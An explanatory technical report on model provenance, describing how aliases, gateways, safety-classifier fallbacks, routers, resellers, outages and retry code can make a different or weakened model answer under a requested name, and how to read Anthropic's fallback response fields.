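# Model provenance and identity in AI pipelines that switch models silently

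## What a model name refers to, and how it can come to mean something else

Model provenance is the record of which AI model produced which output. A program that runs a model on its own machine can keep that record easily because the model is a local file. Most programs that use large language models instead send a request containing the model's name to a company that runs the model for them, and receive text back. The caller mostly takes it on trust that the name reaches the same model today as it did last month, and the same model for every customer. In a chat application, misplaced trust lowers quality somewhat. In research, safety testing and regulation, it can make a claim such as "model X refuses this kind of request" describe some other system.

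### What goes out and what comes back

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, gives an example in which a program sends the model name `claude-opus-5-5`, a limit on the answer's length, and the message "Hello, Claude". The reply contains the text "Hello!", a message identifier, the reason the model stopped writing, a count of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, here 12 in and 6 out), and a `model` field that repeats the string `claude-opus-5-5`. The caller never sees the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that distinguish it from other models.

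The `model` field is only the provider's own statement of which model produced the response. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to models already in service. It found no public mechanism at any of the nine developers that would let an outsider check the field against the weights, instructions and filters actually in use. This report therefore distinguishes the requested model, which is named in the request, from the served model, which produced the response. A caller knows which model they requested but has to infer which one was served.

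Conversations don't help much with the inference. By default, Anthropic's API doesn't store the conversation between requests, so the program sends the full history again at every turn. A ten-turn conversation is therefore ten separate requests, and the request format doesn't require the same model to answer all of them. The earlier replies in the history need not even have come from Claude, since a developer can write them by hand.

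### Configurations, aliases and snapshots

Knowing which model was served is not enough to know what shaped an answer, because the weights are only one part of the configuration. The configuration is everything behind a model name that can affect the output. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) include the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message), retrieval components and tools, the classifiers that screen for misuse, the settings that control how the model samples words, the serving software, the hardware, and the system that routes requests to servers. Providers change these parts on separate schedules. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance rules mostly attach to the weights, while many of the changes happen in the layers around them.

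A model name is either an alias or a snapshot, depending on what the provider promises. An alias is a name that the provider may point at newer versions. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* says that the alias `gpt-5.6` sends requests to a model called `gpt-5.6-sol`, and that `chat-latest` follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, with new versions on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. A snapshot is a name that the provider says is fixed, and it often includes a date. OpenAI's model reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model".

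A name's spelling does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On that same page, the alias and the only listed snapshot are both `gpt-6-astra`. At Anthropic, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, also undated, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* corrects the "common misconception" that the newer dateless names are repointed to newer snapshots.

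Anthropic commits to not updating the "weights or configuration" of an existing snapshot name. On the same page, it explains that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. These statements are consistent only if "configuration" has a narrower meaning on that page than Ristea and Mavroudis give it. In their broader sense, a snapshot name fixes the weights, but part of the configuration can still change.

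### Gateways

Many programs call a gateway instead of calling the model's developer directly. A gateway is an intermediary service that passes requests to models from several providers, so that one account and one address give access to all of them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the gateway checks the caller's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the tokens for billing. The caller's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider. The gateway can therefore read both the prompt and the response, and the caller cannot tell the provider's exact response from a replacement. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways and reports silent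 substitutions among them.

A gateway can also vary what the caller gets while behaving as documented. Several companies may host the same model, particularly if it is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights for anyone to run. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the gateway measures each host's price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random for each request, with better hosts more likely to be chosen. If that host fails, the gateway switches to a backup unless the caller has disabled this. It restricts the choice to particular hosts only if the caller requests it.

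In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers in their sample from the last quarter of 2025 offered DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model. They argue that a model name doesn't describe precisely enough what a customer uses, because providers differ in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they report errors, and all of these change over time. They also separate three kinds of claim that people tend to confuse. A claim about a checkpoint concerns one exact set of released weights, a claim about a variant concerns a named version, such as a dated release or one tuned to follow instructions, and a claim about a family covers a group of related variants. People who say they used the same model may therefore have used the same family but different checkpoints.

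Some unofficial resellers of access to proprietary models do not document where they send requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these resellers shadow APIs. It excludes OpenRouter from the category because OpenRouter discloses its routing.

### Substitution, degradation and drift

A mismatch between what a caller asked for and what answered can arise in three ways.

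Substitution means that a different model answers under the requested model's name or in its place. For example, a reseller might charge for GPT-5 but forward the prompts to a cheaper model. Poor answers alone don't establish substitution, because an unstable service can also give worse answers than the official one. Zhang and colleagues therefore speak of evidence for substitution only where the outputs match the statistical pattern of a specific other model.

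Degradation means that the same model answers in a weakened form. This usually happens through quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time but sometimes reduces quality. Abraham and Bucknall illustrate how little customers may know about this with two hosting companies, Together AI and Groq, which both serve OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI publishes the precision it uses, a format called MXFP4. Groq does not publish its precision, so its customers have no figure to check, though it may well be serving the model at full quality.

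Drift means that the configuration behind an unchanged name changes over time. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek moved the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. In April 2025, a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the label stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

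Whether a change counts as drift or substitution depends partly on whose perspective is taken. A customer who built a product on the first `deepseek-chat` could fairly complain that a different model was answering by the tenth release, but for DeepSeek the name had always meant the current version. The distinction is still useful because testing for substitution requires comparing the service with the genuine model, while testing for drift requires comparing it with its own earlier behavior.

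Any of the three can be silent or disclosed. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider has not published a notice tying it to a named version and a date. By that test, the drift of `deepseek-chat` was disclosed, since the releases appear in DeepSeek's public notes. OpenAI disclosed a less visible change on 3 February 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster on a reworked serving system with the weights unchanged. On 13 March it announced a fix to the part of GPT-5.4 that reads images and told customers that some results might improve. Both models kept their names, so an automated pipeline that logs only model names would have recorded neither change. It would also have had trouble following the announcements, since only two of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish their change notes in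 a form that software can read.

A fallback is a planned switch to another model when the requested one declines or is unavailable. If the caller set it up, the switch is not secret, but the answer still comes from a different model from the one named in the request.

### When a claim about a model is bound

Ristea and Mavroudis turn the worry about names into a definition, in three steps. The first is resolution. Let *I* be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* the set of possible configurations. A resolution *r* maps each identifier *i* to a configuration, or to the symbol ⊥ if the identifier leads nowhere:

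*r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

The second step is to define stability over a context *C*, which may be a stretch of time, a country, a group of users or some combination. The resolution of an identifier *i* is stable over *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*), the configuration that *i* yields at observation *c*, is the same for every *c* in *C*. The name "GPT-4o" may well have been stable over a single afternoon in April 2025, but it was not stable over the whole month.

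The third step concerns claims. A safety claim about the system called *i*, meant for use in context *C*, is bound if

stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥.

The second condition is needed to rule out retired names. A name that the provider has retired leads to ⊥ every time, so it is perfectly stable, but a claim about it is useless to anyone who wants to check it.

A claim that isn't bound to a specific version of a model can be true, but another laboratory may be unable to check it. Suppose one laboratory reports that a model refuses a certain class of harmful request, and a second queries the same name a month later and finds that the model complies. If the name referred to the same system all month, either the first result was wrong or the two laboratories measured differently. If it didn't, the change of system could also explain the discrepancy. The second laboratory cannot tell which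 explanation is right.

Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable when the same name leads to "materially" different configurations, and they include hardware and serving software in the configuration. If every change in hardware or software counted as material, almost every hosted name would be unstable almost all the time. It seems more sensible to judge what is material by the claim being made about the model. OpenAI's faster serving system for GPT-5.2 plainly matters to a claim about response times, but somebody would have to measure whether it matters to a claim about refusals.

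Ordinary files avoid this problem because they can be identified by a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and anyone who has the file can repeat the computation. Git, the system most programmers use to keep successive versions of their code, identifies each saved version by a hash. It also has two weaker kinds of name, which are tags, which people can move but by convention don't, and branches, which are meant to move. A model alias is like a branch, while a snapshot name is like a tag because someone has promised not to change what it refers to.

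Most hosted models have no equivalent of the hash. The caller has no file to compute one from, and the configuration includes much more than one file. Abraham and Bucknall found only one host, Replicate, that identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. Even there, a caller who receives only text relies on Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

### An audit with three models in it

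Automated safety testing adds to the problem because one result involves several model names. Petri is an open-source tool for such testing. Anthropic built it and reports using it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it. Each run involves three models: an auditor that writes the test prompts and steers the conversation, a target that is being tested, and a judge that scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* shows a command that names each one separately, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor, GPT-5 mini as target and Claude Opus 4.6 as judge.

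Real Petri conversations can run to 30 turns, with 38 built-in scoring dimensions. Suppose a simpler audit uses 1,000 prompts, of which 400 are dangerous (they ask for help with something harmful) and 600 are not. The auditor writes each prompt, the target answers once, and the judge gives the answer one score. All three models are behind the same gateway, which receives 3,000 requests in total, three for each row of the results table.

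The target, auditor or judge can each change while the other two stay the same. If the target's provider tightens a safety classifier after prompt 500, a different configuration of the target answers the second half of the audit. If the judge's host runs short of capacity for ten minutes, the gateway may send a few dozen transcripts to a second host that runs the judge at lower precision. If the auditor's name is an alias that starts pointing to a different model between this month's run and next month's, the second run asks the same target different questions. Each row of results can therefore have any of eight combinations of switched and unswitched roles, and only one of those combinations consists entirely of the requested models.

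Small switching rates add up across the roles. If 1% of requests go to the wrong model, independently of one another, the chance that all three requests for a row go to the right model is 0.99³, or about 97%. Around 30 of the 1,000 rows would then contain at least one switch.

The independence assumption probably doesn't hold, however. A classifier or fallback that reacts to dangerous content could be triggered by the 400 rows that contain it, but should not be triggered by the other 600. It can also be triggered more than once in the same row, because the auditor writes the dangerous prompt, the target receives it, and the judge reads it in the transcript.

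## Where in a pipeline models get switched

A request from the caller's code may pass through a reseller, a gateway, a hosting company, a router and a safety classifier before it reaches a set of weights. Any of these can change which model answers. Model developers usually document the switches they make themselves, at least in general terms. Callers tend to hear less about switches made further from the developer. The caller's own code can also switch models, following a rule that someone wrote deliberately and may since have forgotten.

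### Safety classifiers

When a provider's safety classifier, a smaller AI system, flags a request, the provider can block it. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have often sent flagged requests to a different model instead.

OpenAI began testing automatic model switching in ChatGPT in September 2025. If a conversation with GPT-4o turned to a sensitive or emotional topic, ChatGPT could switch to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the system decided message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". Users who didn't ask could easily miss the change. According to Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users also couldn't turn the routing off, and one called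 the model picker "basically UI theater".

OpenAI applied the same idea to programming in February 2026 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. On release day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a documentation page for its coding tool Codex, explains that classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at hacking.

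OpenAI introduced rerouting notices in Codex in stages. On 12 February a Codex subscriber found that the tool had become slower and felt different, turned on logging, and saw `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` recorded as the model behind a completed response. The subscriber's post, *Ask HN* (2026), is good evidence that a switch happened, but one log line can't establish what triggered it. When OpenAI wrote the Codex page, only a test version of the command-line tool showed a rerouting message, and the other clients were due to follow within days. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how, by the end of April, users could see the rerouting in the product and in the response logs.

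OpenAI's early checks also applied to whole accounts. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the enforcement lapsed. If an audit ran 400 dangerous prompts before 600 harmless ones, GPT-5.2 might answer the harmless ones too, which could be worse than a switch on the dangerous prompts alone.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a different approach in its general API, which returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`, so the caller knows the request was not answered. According to the same page, the model behind an alias can also depend on what access OpenAI has approved for the customer, so two laboratories that send the same model name at the same time may reach different models.

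Anthropic built visible switching into Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model that only vetted partners can use. The difference is a set of safeguards, including classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models sets out what happens when a classifier triggers:

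- In the apps, the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers, and the user sees which model did so.
- In the API, the default is to block the request and return a reason. Developers can opt in to a fallback, which the response then records.
- In some other interfaces, the fallback is automatic, developers cannot turn it off, and a session event marks each one.

How often a fallback switches models depends heavily on the work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's report at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5's published score of 84.3% therefore measures a mixture of the two models, and it falls between 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 88% for Mythos 5. The score is a fair guide to what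 a customer would get, but it understates what Fable 5's weights can do.

The mixture of models that answers Fable 5 queries has changed since launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 now takes over for biology and AI development, while Opus 4.8 still handles offensive cybersecurity. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. Fable 5's biology answers from June and September therefore come from different mixtures of models, which affects any comparison between them.

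These classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. In the apps, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also lists fallbacks between Opus models, from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 for biology and from either to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

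### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Fable 5's system card originally described another safeguard, under which Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, instead of falling back to another model. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or specialised chips. The card stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

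Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text before the model reads it. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

This was degradation, not substitution. A response that named Fable 5 as its source would have been accurate, and a test that looked for the statistical pattern of some cheaper model would have had nothing to find. (Fine-tuning blurs the line a little, because a few of the weights do differ.)

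Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have about a 74% chance of containing no affected requests. But a researcher who measures how well public models can help with AI development mostly sends the kind of request the limits target, and could have spent weeks measuring the weakened version.

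Anthropic said its motive was safety, as it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It added that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service.

Fierce criticism came within hours, much of it collected in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the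 limits would hinder people who build AI for medical research.

Some of these complaints are about the secrecy and others are about the restriction itself. Lambert's essay in Interconnects is mostly about the secrecy. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it hadn't built one for AI research. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, similarly defends Anthropic's right to keep competitors from using the model this way, but calls the original method a serious mistake. Howard's objection would apply even if Anthropic were fully open about the limits.

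Anthropic quickly backed down. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let the company ship sooner with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 in the apps and return a refusal reason in the API. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

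The hidden limits were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because Anthropic had described them in a dated document about a named model. But a user who had read all 319 pages of that document still couldn't have told which answers the limits had weakened. A record of which model produced which output requires marking the individual answers that a policy affects, which is a separate kind of disclosure from publishing the policy.

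### Routers for cost and capability

A provider may also choose a model because it is cheaper, faster or better suited to the request. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, explains that it was a group of variants, including a main model, a smaller and faster version of it, and several "thinking" models, and that a router picked between them for each job. Many users had taken it for a single model. Users complained of uneven quality and a loss of control. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for pro users and announced that it had fixed faults in the routing.

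OpenAI used the name "GPT-5" for the whole arrangement, so it is hard to call this substitution. But a sentence like "GPT-5 got this sum wrong" no longer identified which model had made the mistake. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, suspected that the router sometimes split one query between models and combined their contradictory answers, but he couldn't confirm this from outside. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, pointed out that outsiders couldn't rule out a router behind GPT-4 either.

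Usage limits can also trigger a switch. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Plus and Go subscribers get 160 GPT-5.5 messages in each three-hour window, after which ChatGPT silently switches them to another model. A long batch of work could then start on one model and finish on another, with nothing in the prompts to explain the change.

Some coding tools have an automatic mode that chooses the model for the user. Because the user never names a model, there is no requested model to compare with the one that answered. Whether anyone can later find out which model wrote a given function depends on what the tool recorded at the time.

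### Moved aliases and retired models

When a provider releases a new model, it can move an alias to the new version, return an error for a retired name, or keep the retired name working but send its requests to another model. DeepSeek has repeatedly moved aliases and redirected retired names, and in September 2026 it came close to doing the latter on a much larger scale.

On 10 September, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than its flagship, V4 Pro. In the release announcement, DeepSeek (2026) wrote that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September all requests for `deepseek-v4-pro` would go to V4.1 Flash, at Flash prices, until it released V4.1 Pro, for which it gave no date. In *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, lionkor (2026) posted the message that DeepSeek sent to API users. In that message, DeepSeek justified the plan with tests in which V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively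 surpassed" V4 Pro. It also invited feedback from customers who were comparing the two models, which they had about four days to do before the switch.

DeepSeek never made the switch. It announced the rerouting on 9 September, postponed it on the 10th, and on the 11th decided to keep V4 Pro running at its existing price because users had asked for it, according to *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home.

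DeepSeek did reroute two less prominent names, `deepseek-v4-flash` and `deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp`. According to its *Change Log*, both now point "temporarily" to V4.1 Flash because the company has retired the models they referred to. DeepSeek had released the second, an experimental model, only twenty days earlier.

Someone reconstructing these events from documents could easily get them wrong. On 10 September, The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) quoted DeepSeek's change log as announcing the V4 Pro rerouting. The entry for that date now gives the decision to keep V4 Pro, so DeepSeek must have rewritten it under the old date. The release announcement still gave the original plan in mid-November. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported the plan accurately when it appeared, but the rerouting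 in its headline didn't take place. A researcher who relied on either the release announcement or the TechNode article would conclude that every V4 Pro result after 14 September came from Flash.

DeepSeek kept V4 Pro available, but the model had already changed. On 13 August, DeepSeek moved `deepseek-v4-pro` from a preview to the full release without changing its name or calling method. The older alias `deepseek-reasoner` changed even more. In January 2025 it referred to a separate reasoning model, R1, but from August 2025 it referred to the "thinking mode" of the same model that `deepseek-chat` invoked. DeepSeek's own entry for the January launch is confusing because it introduces `deepseek-reasoner` as R1 and then states that the name invokes DeepSeek-V3.

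### Hosts and gateways

A host that compresses an open-weight model decides to do so when it sets up the service, and every customer gets the compressed copy until the host changes it. A gateway can make the difference vary from request to request. Suppose four hosts offer the same model, one of them compressed to a lower precision, and the gateway chooses evenly among them. About a quarter of a caller's requests then reach the compressed copy, scattered through the run. The caller can avoid this by restricting the gateway to particular hosts, but needs some idea of which ones compress, and some hosts, like Groq, don't publish their precision.

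Outages cause more sudden switches. On 20 July 2026, GitHub's supplier of GPT-5.3 Codex was returning intermittent errors. In its public incident log, GitHub (2026) told users at 17:21 UTC that it was automatically rerouting traffic to reduce the impact, but did not say where the traffic was going. It declared the incident over at 18:37. The traffic may have gone to another host of GPT-5.3 Codex, possibly with the same weights, or to a different model as a fallback. In the second case, rerouted users received code from a model they had not selected. Users who read the 17:21 update could tell that traffic was being rerouted, but not whether the model had changed.

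Both practices have ordinary engineering reasons behind them. Some gateways also substitute models without telling anyone, as Lin and colleagues found.

### Resellers

A reseller that charges for an expensive model can make money by serving a cheap one instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, from Anthropic, gives Fable 5's launch price as $50 per million output tokens. DeepSeek charges 4 yuan per million for V4.1 Flash off-peak and 8 yuan at peak times, or roughly $0.60 to $1.10. A dishonest reseller that sold "Fable 5" but forwarded the prompts to V4.1 Flash would pay DeepSeek around 1 to 2% of Anthropic's price per output token. It could offer a large discount and still keep most of what its customers paid.

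This hypothetical example explains why shadow APIs, the undocumented resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied, call for more suspicion than a gateway with published routing rules. A reseller can increase its profit by switching models on any request, and it can put whatever name the customer expects in the reply's `model` field. A careful reseller might send some requests to the genuine model to make the substitution harder to notice.

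### Retry rules in the caller's own code

Developers often write a rule that resends failed requests to a second model, so that a temporary problem at one provider doesn't stop an overnight run. The person who analyses the results may not notice the switch, particularly if a colleague wrote the rule or the results file records only the model that the pipeline requested first.

Providers also report blocked requests differently. When OpenAI's API blocks a request on cybersecurity grounds, it returns an error. When Anthropic's API blocks a Fable request and the developer has not set up a fallback, it returns status 200, the web code for success, and gives the refusal as the reason the model stopped.

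If a pipeline tries a backup model after any error, a prompt blocked on OpenAI's API would go to the backup, whose answer could be recorded under the OpenAI model's name. A prompt blocked on Anthropic's API would not trigger the backup, and the pipeline might store an empty or unfinished answer as Fable's. A comparison of how the two models handle dangerous requests would then be wrong about both.

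### Why providers switch, and why callers need to know

Anthropic's case for switching models on safety grounds starts with the difficulty of telling good uses of biology from bad ones. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and a request to study such a toxin can look the same whatever the motive. A broad classifier with a fallback let Anthropic release Fable 5 without first solving that problem. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People whose harmless questions triggered the classifier got an answer from Opus instead of a refusal, which was probably better for most of them.

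Availability and cost are simpler reasons to switch models. Rerouting a request usually helps the customer more than returning an error. Cheap models are good enough for many jobs, and routing also lets a provider keep using older models it has already paid to train. DeepSeek's abandoned plan would have cut the off-peak output price for V4 Pro customers from 13.5 to 4 yuan per million tokens.

A model that is better on average can still break a particular product. The AI Downside cites a developer of education software who has to repeat a content-safety review whenever the underlying model changes, because each new model follows the safety instructions a little differently. That developer needs to know about a switch even if the new model is better at everything DeepSeek measured. Researchers also need to know, because a claim about the old model has to be tested on that model.

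Secrecy is defensible only where someone is trying to get round a safeguard. A visible fallback has a real drawback there, because it shows an attacker which wordings trigger the classifier. Anthropic nevertheless accepted that drawback from the first day for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attacker could do great harm. It says that hiding the AI-development limits gave it speed and precision. When a provider switches models to cut costs or handle an outage, there is no attacker to hide the switch from, and it is difficult to see what secrecy would protect other than the provider's margins or reputation.

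Disclosure also has to reach whoever relies on the output. A banner in an app informs the person looking at the screen, but an automated pipeline needs the served model's name in the response itself. Users of Anthropic's apps can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation until they decide what to do.

| Switching point | Trigger | What answers | Notice given |
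|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT safety routing (September 2025) | Sensitive or emotional topic | GPT-5 or a reasoning model, for that message | ChatGPT names the model if the user asks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting (February 2026) | Suspected cyberattack work, or repeated flags on the account | GPT-5.2 | Model name in the logs; in-product notices added in stages |
| Fable 5 fallback | Cybersecurity, biology or, since June 2026, AI-development classifier | An Opus model | Notice and label in the apps; refusal reason or recorded fallback in the API |
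| Fable 5 hidden limits (June 2026, withdrawn within days) | Request for help with frontier AI development | Fable 5, weakened | A passage in the system card; nothing on individual answers |
| GPT-5 router at launch | The router's judgement of each job | One of several GPT-5 variants | General description of the system |
| ChatGPT usage limit | More than 160 GPT-5.5 messages in three hours | Another model | Documented limit; Vaughan calls the switch itself silent |
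| Moved alias | New release | The newer version | Usually a change-log entry |
| Retired DeepSeek V4 Flash names | Release of V4.1 Flash | V4.1 Flash | Change log and release announcement |
| Host that compresses weights | Cost of memory and computing | The same model at lower precision | Varies; some hosts publish the precision |
| Rerouting during an outage | Errors from the usual supplier | Another host or another model | Sometimes a status page |
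| Dishonest reseller | Profit on each request | A cheaper model | None |
| Caller's retry rule | Error, timeout or refusal | The backup that the developer chose | Only what the caller's own code records |

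## What a pipeline's records show about the served model

A pipeline can record a switch only if the response contains the served model's name and the pipeline's code saves it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses both contain this name, but code that reads it from the wrong place or at the wrong moment can attribute an answer to a model that didn't generate it. The name is also only as reliable as the company that sent the response, which may be a reseller rather than the model's developer.

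### A Claude response after a fallback

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, gives an example in which a caller requests Claude Fable 5 and lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier declines the request before the model writes anything, and Opus 4.8 answers. The caller gets a single response that records the switch in three places:

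- The top-level `model` field contains `claude-opus-4-8`, the model that produced the returned message.
- The content starts with a block of type `fallback`, which gives the model that declined (`from`), the model that took over (`to`) and the reason (`trigger`), in this case a refusal in the category `cyber`.
- A list called `usage.iterations` has an entry for each attempt. Fable 5's entry has the type `message` and shows 535 input tokens and no output. Opus 4.8's entry has the type `fallback_message` and shows 412 tokens in and 264 out.

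The `to` name is always the exact identifier of the model that continued. The `from` name may be an alias because, when the requested model declines, Anthropic copies the string the caller sent.

The top-level token totals cover only the attempt that produced the answer. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including those in biology, so a bill that exceeds the logged totals may indicate unrecorded fallbacks.

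Callers can also let Anthropic choose the fallback model based on the type of refusal. Anthropic does not list these choices in the part of its API that describes each model, and it tells callers to check the response to see which model answered.

### Turns and streams that mislead a simple log

A search for `fallback` blocks will miss many of the answers that a fallback model writes. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's servers keep a record for about an hour of which model took over, and they send later turns directly to that model if those requests also have fallbacks enabled. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and its purpose is to avoid paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably decline again. No model declines these later turns, so the responses contain no `fallback` block.

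Suppose Fable 5 declines the third turn of a ten-turn conversation, and Opus 4.8 answers that turn and the remaining seven within the hour. Counting `fallback` blocks in the log would attribute one turn to Opus and nine to Fable, when Opus wrote eight and Fable wrote two.

Sticky routing is also hard to predict. Anthropic describes it as best-effort, so any turn may go to Fable 5 again. The servers identify a conversation by a hash of its earlier messages and apply the routing across the caller's whole organisation. Presumably, if a colleague replays the same conversation half an hour later, the servers may skip Fable 5 for the next turn.

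A streamed response starts with an event called `message_start` that contains a model name. If the classifier stops Fable 5 partway through an answer, `message_start` has already gone out with Fable 5's name in it. Opus 4.8 then continues from the partial text in the same stream. Code that saves the name from the opening event will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5, including the part that Opus 4.8 wrote.

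If Fable 5 declines partway through a non-streaming response, Anthropic drops its partial text, and Opus 4.8 answers without seeing it. The response then looks as if Fable 5 had declined at the start, except that Fable 5's entry in `usage.iterations` shows some output tokens.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), an Anthropic guide from the day of the model's launch, recommends `usage.iterations` as the reliable check for every turn. The guide says that a stream contains no fallback event if the classifier acts before any output, but Anthropic's later documentation says that such a stream starts with a `fallback` block. Code that reads `usage.iterations` from the finished response works either way.

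The guide's sample code wrongly treats any `fallback_message` entry as proof that a fallback model served the response. The entry also appears when every model in the list has declined. Anthropic's newer sample code also checks the stop reason.

A safe rule is therefore to wait for the complete response and check the stop reason first. If it is `refusal`, no model has answered, and Anthropic advises discarding any partial text. Otherwise, the `fallback_message` entry names the served model, or the top-level `model` field does if there is no such entry. If a stream changes models partway, the `fallback` block marks the boundary between the two models' text.

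| What happened | What the response contains | Served model |
|---|---|---|
| The requested model answered | No `fallback_message` entry | The one in the `model` field |
| The requested model declined before any output | A `fallback` block at the start; an entry for each attempt | The one in the `fallback_message` entry |
| Sticky routing sent the turn straight to the fallback | No `fallback` block; a `fallback_message` entry, but no entry for the requested model | The one in the `fallback_message` entry |
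| The requested model declined partway through a stream | The requested model's name in `message_start`; a `fallback` block after the partial output | The requested model before the block, the fallback after it |
| The requested model declined partway, without streaming | A `fallback` block at the start; output tokens on the declined attempt | The one in the `fallback_message` entry |
| Every model declined | The stop reason `refusal`, along with a `fallback_message` entry | None |
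| The fallback model was overloaded | The stop reason `refusal`; a suggested model in `recommended_model` | None |

In the last case, the model in `recommended_model` never ran. It is only Anthropic's suggestion for a retry.

These rules apply when Anthropic's servers switch models. If the caller's own code resends a declined request to Opus 4.8, the requested and served models match, and nothing in the second response shows that the pipeline first requested Fable 5. The pipeline therefore needs to store the intended model for each result separately from the model named in each request. Anthropic's developer library can handle the retry instead, and it avoids this problem by adding its own `fallback` blocks.

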